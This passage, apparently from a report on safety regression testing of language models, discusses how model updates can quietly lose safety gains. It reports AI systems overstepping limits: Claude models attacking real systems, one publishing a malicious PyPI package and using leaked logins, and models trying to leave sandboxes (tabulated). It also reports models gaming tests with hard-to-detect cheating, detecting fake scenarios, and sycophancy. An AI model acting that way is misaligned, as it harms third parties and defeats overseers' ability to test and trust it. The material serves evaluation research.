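On a test of 500 prompts, the combined rise would stand out from chance but none of the three small rises would on its own, so each team could honestly report that its change was safe. The example assumes that the effects add, and the combined rise would be larger if the changes reinforced one another. For example, a persistent model that also refuses less will pursue to the end some harmful tasks that it would otherwise have declined or abandoned.

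It is hard to tell afterwards which change pushed the rise over the limit. Removing any one of the three brings the rise back to 2.8 or 2.9 points, under the limit, so all three look responsible and each team can blame the other two. Ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, too many to test. The developer only needs to test the combination it will release, but it has to run every safety test on that combination and not rely on results for the individual changes.

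OpenAI tentatively explained the sycophancy of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o this way, but it published no experiment that tested the changes separately, so the explanation is plausible but unproved.

The risk also affects people who modify open models. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging several adapters (add-on weights of the kind LoRA produces) may invalidate the safety assumptions under which each was tested.

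### What regression testing can catch

Software engineers use regression testing to preserve earlier improvements. After every change, they rerun a set of inputs with known correct outputs. *CASPER* (2026) defines a failure on any of these inputs as an indication of a fault.

A rule that allows no failures doesn't work for language models, because their answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 test prompts safely 99.5% of the time. It will fail about five on an average run, and it has only a 0.7% chance of failing none. The rule would block almost every release, including an exact copy of the old model. Developers have to compare failure rates instead, which leaves uncertainty about small differences.

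The tests are still useful. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on someone else's model block an update until it passes such tests, since providers can change a model without announcing a new version. In trials on several model versions, testing separate kinds of risk revealed declines in performance that did not show up in overall scores.

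Whether a test detects a safety regression can depend on which versions it compares and how many answers it samples. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the security of code written by successive models and measures how far that security lags behind the code's functionality. For the Chinese families Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened in the middle generation and had narrowed by the newest. Comparing only the oldest and newest versions would have missed this setback, as would asking each model for a single answer, because the widening appeared only with 50 answers per task.

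Old tests become less informative once the developer trains on them. A model can learn the particular prompts, or the style of attack they share, without learning the general behaviour. That may be why Grok 4.6 improved on xAI's own jailbreaks but not on an outside set. METR similarly warns that a developer shouldn't be reassured by training away all the cheating it can detect, because the training also favours cheating that is harder to detect. Keeping test prompts hidden, as in Google's assurance evaluations, prevents developers from training on them.

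The Gemma researchers used attacks that searched for each model's own weak points. They argue that a static benchmark would have missed Gemma 3's decline in safety entirely.

Regression tests also can't cover behaviour that older models never had the ability or occasion to show. In four incidents Anthropic reported in summer 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to reach a security company's database.

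Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one and added it to its standard tests, along with scenarios in which a model can finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

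| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The Opus models improved with every release on the sandbox test. On the hacking exercise, however, Opus 4.8 behaved clearly worse than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 still behaved worse than Opus 4.6. A company that ran only the sandbox test would have seen steady progress.

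The rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the AI auditor that ran the scenarios was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that the situation was in some way fake. The new scenarios will catch a later Claude model that repeats these faults, but Anthropic expects that its tests still have other gaps.

### Whether stronger models keep more of their safety

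Some evidence supports the fourth premise. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compares older and newer models on the same combinations of task and agent software, and counts the combinations in which a model had a safety failure in at least one of four runs. The counts imply that Qwen3.5-27B failed on 86% of its 812 combinations and Qwen3.8-27B on 48%. Claude Opus's failure rate fell from 56% in version 4.6 to 25% in version 4.8.

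Very little got worse. Opus 4.8 was clean on 227 combinations where Opus 4.6 had failed, and failed on only seven where Opus 4.6 had been clean. For Qwen the numbers were 310 and five. A regression test that allowed no failures would have rejected both newer models, though they were much safer. OpenAI's models improved less. On the combinations where both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least once, the average share of failed runs fell only from 93.6% to 89.0%.

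These gains are large, but they cover only one dimension. Opus 4.8 still did worse than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's hacking exercise, 39% against 21%. The benchmark also doesn't show why the newer models did better. They may generalise better from the same safety training, or their developers may have given them more of it.

Comparing large and small models of the same generation helps a little to isolate the role of capability. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scores Gemini models for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. In the 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash 1.71. Both improved in the 3.0 generation, where Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Greater capability alone can't explain this, because the more capable model was more sycophantic in one generation and less in the next. Google probably changed how it trained the models.

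Results on cheating are just as mixed. Rogero compares several benchmarks and finds that stronger models cheated more on two of them, with one company's models as an exception in each, and less on a third.

Anthropic's search for the origin of Mythos 5's behaviour gives the most direct evidence of what preserves a safety gain. The company looked for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing its task. It found no single cause, but biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models and was least frequent in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training, which may explain some of the decline. If so, newer models improved partly because Anthropic increased that training, and a later model that received less of it could lose the gain.
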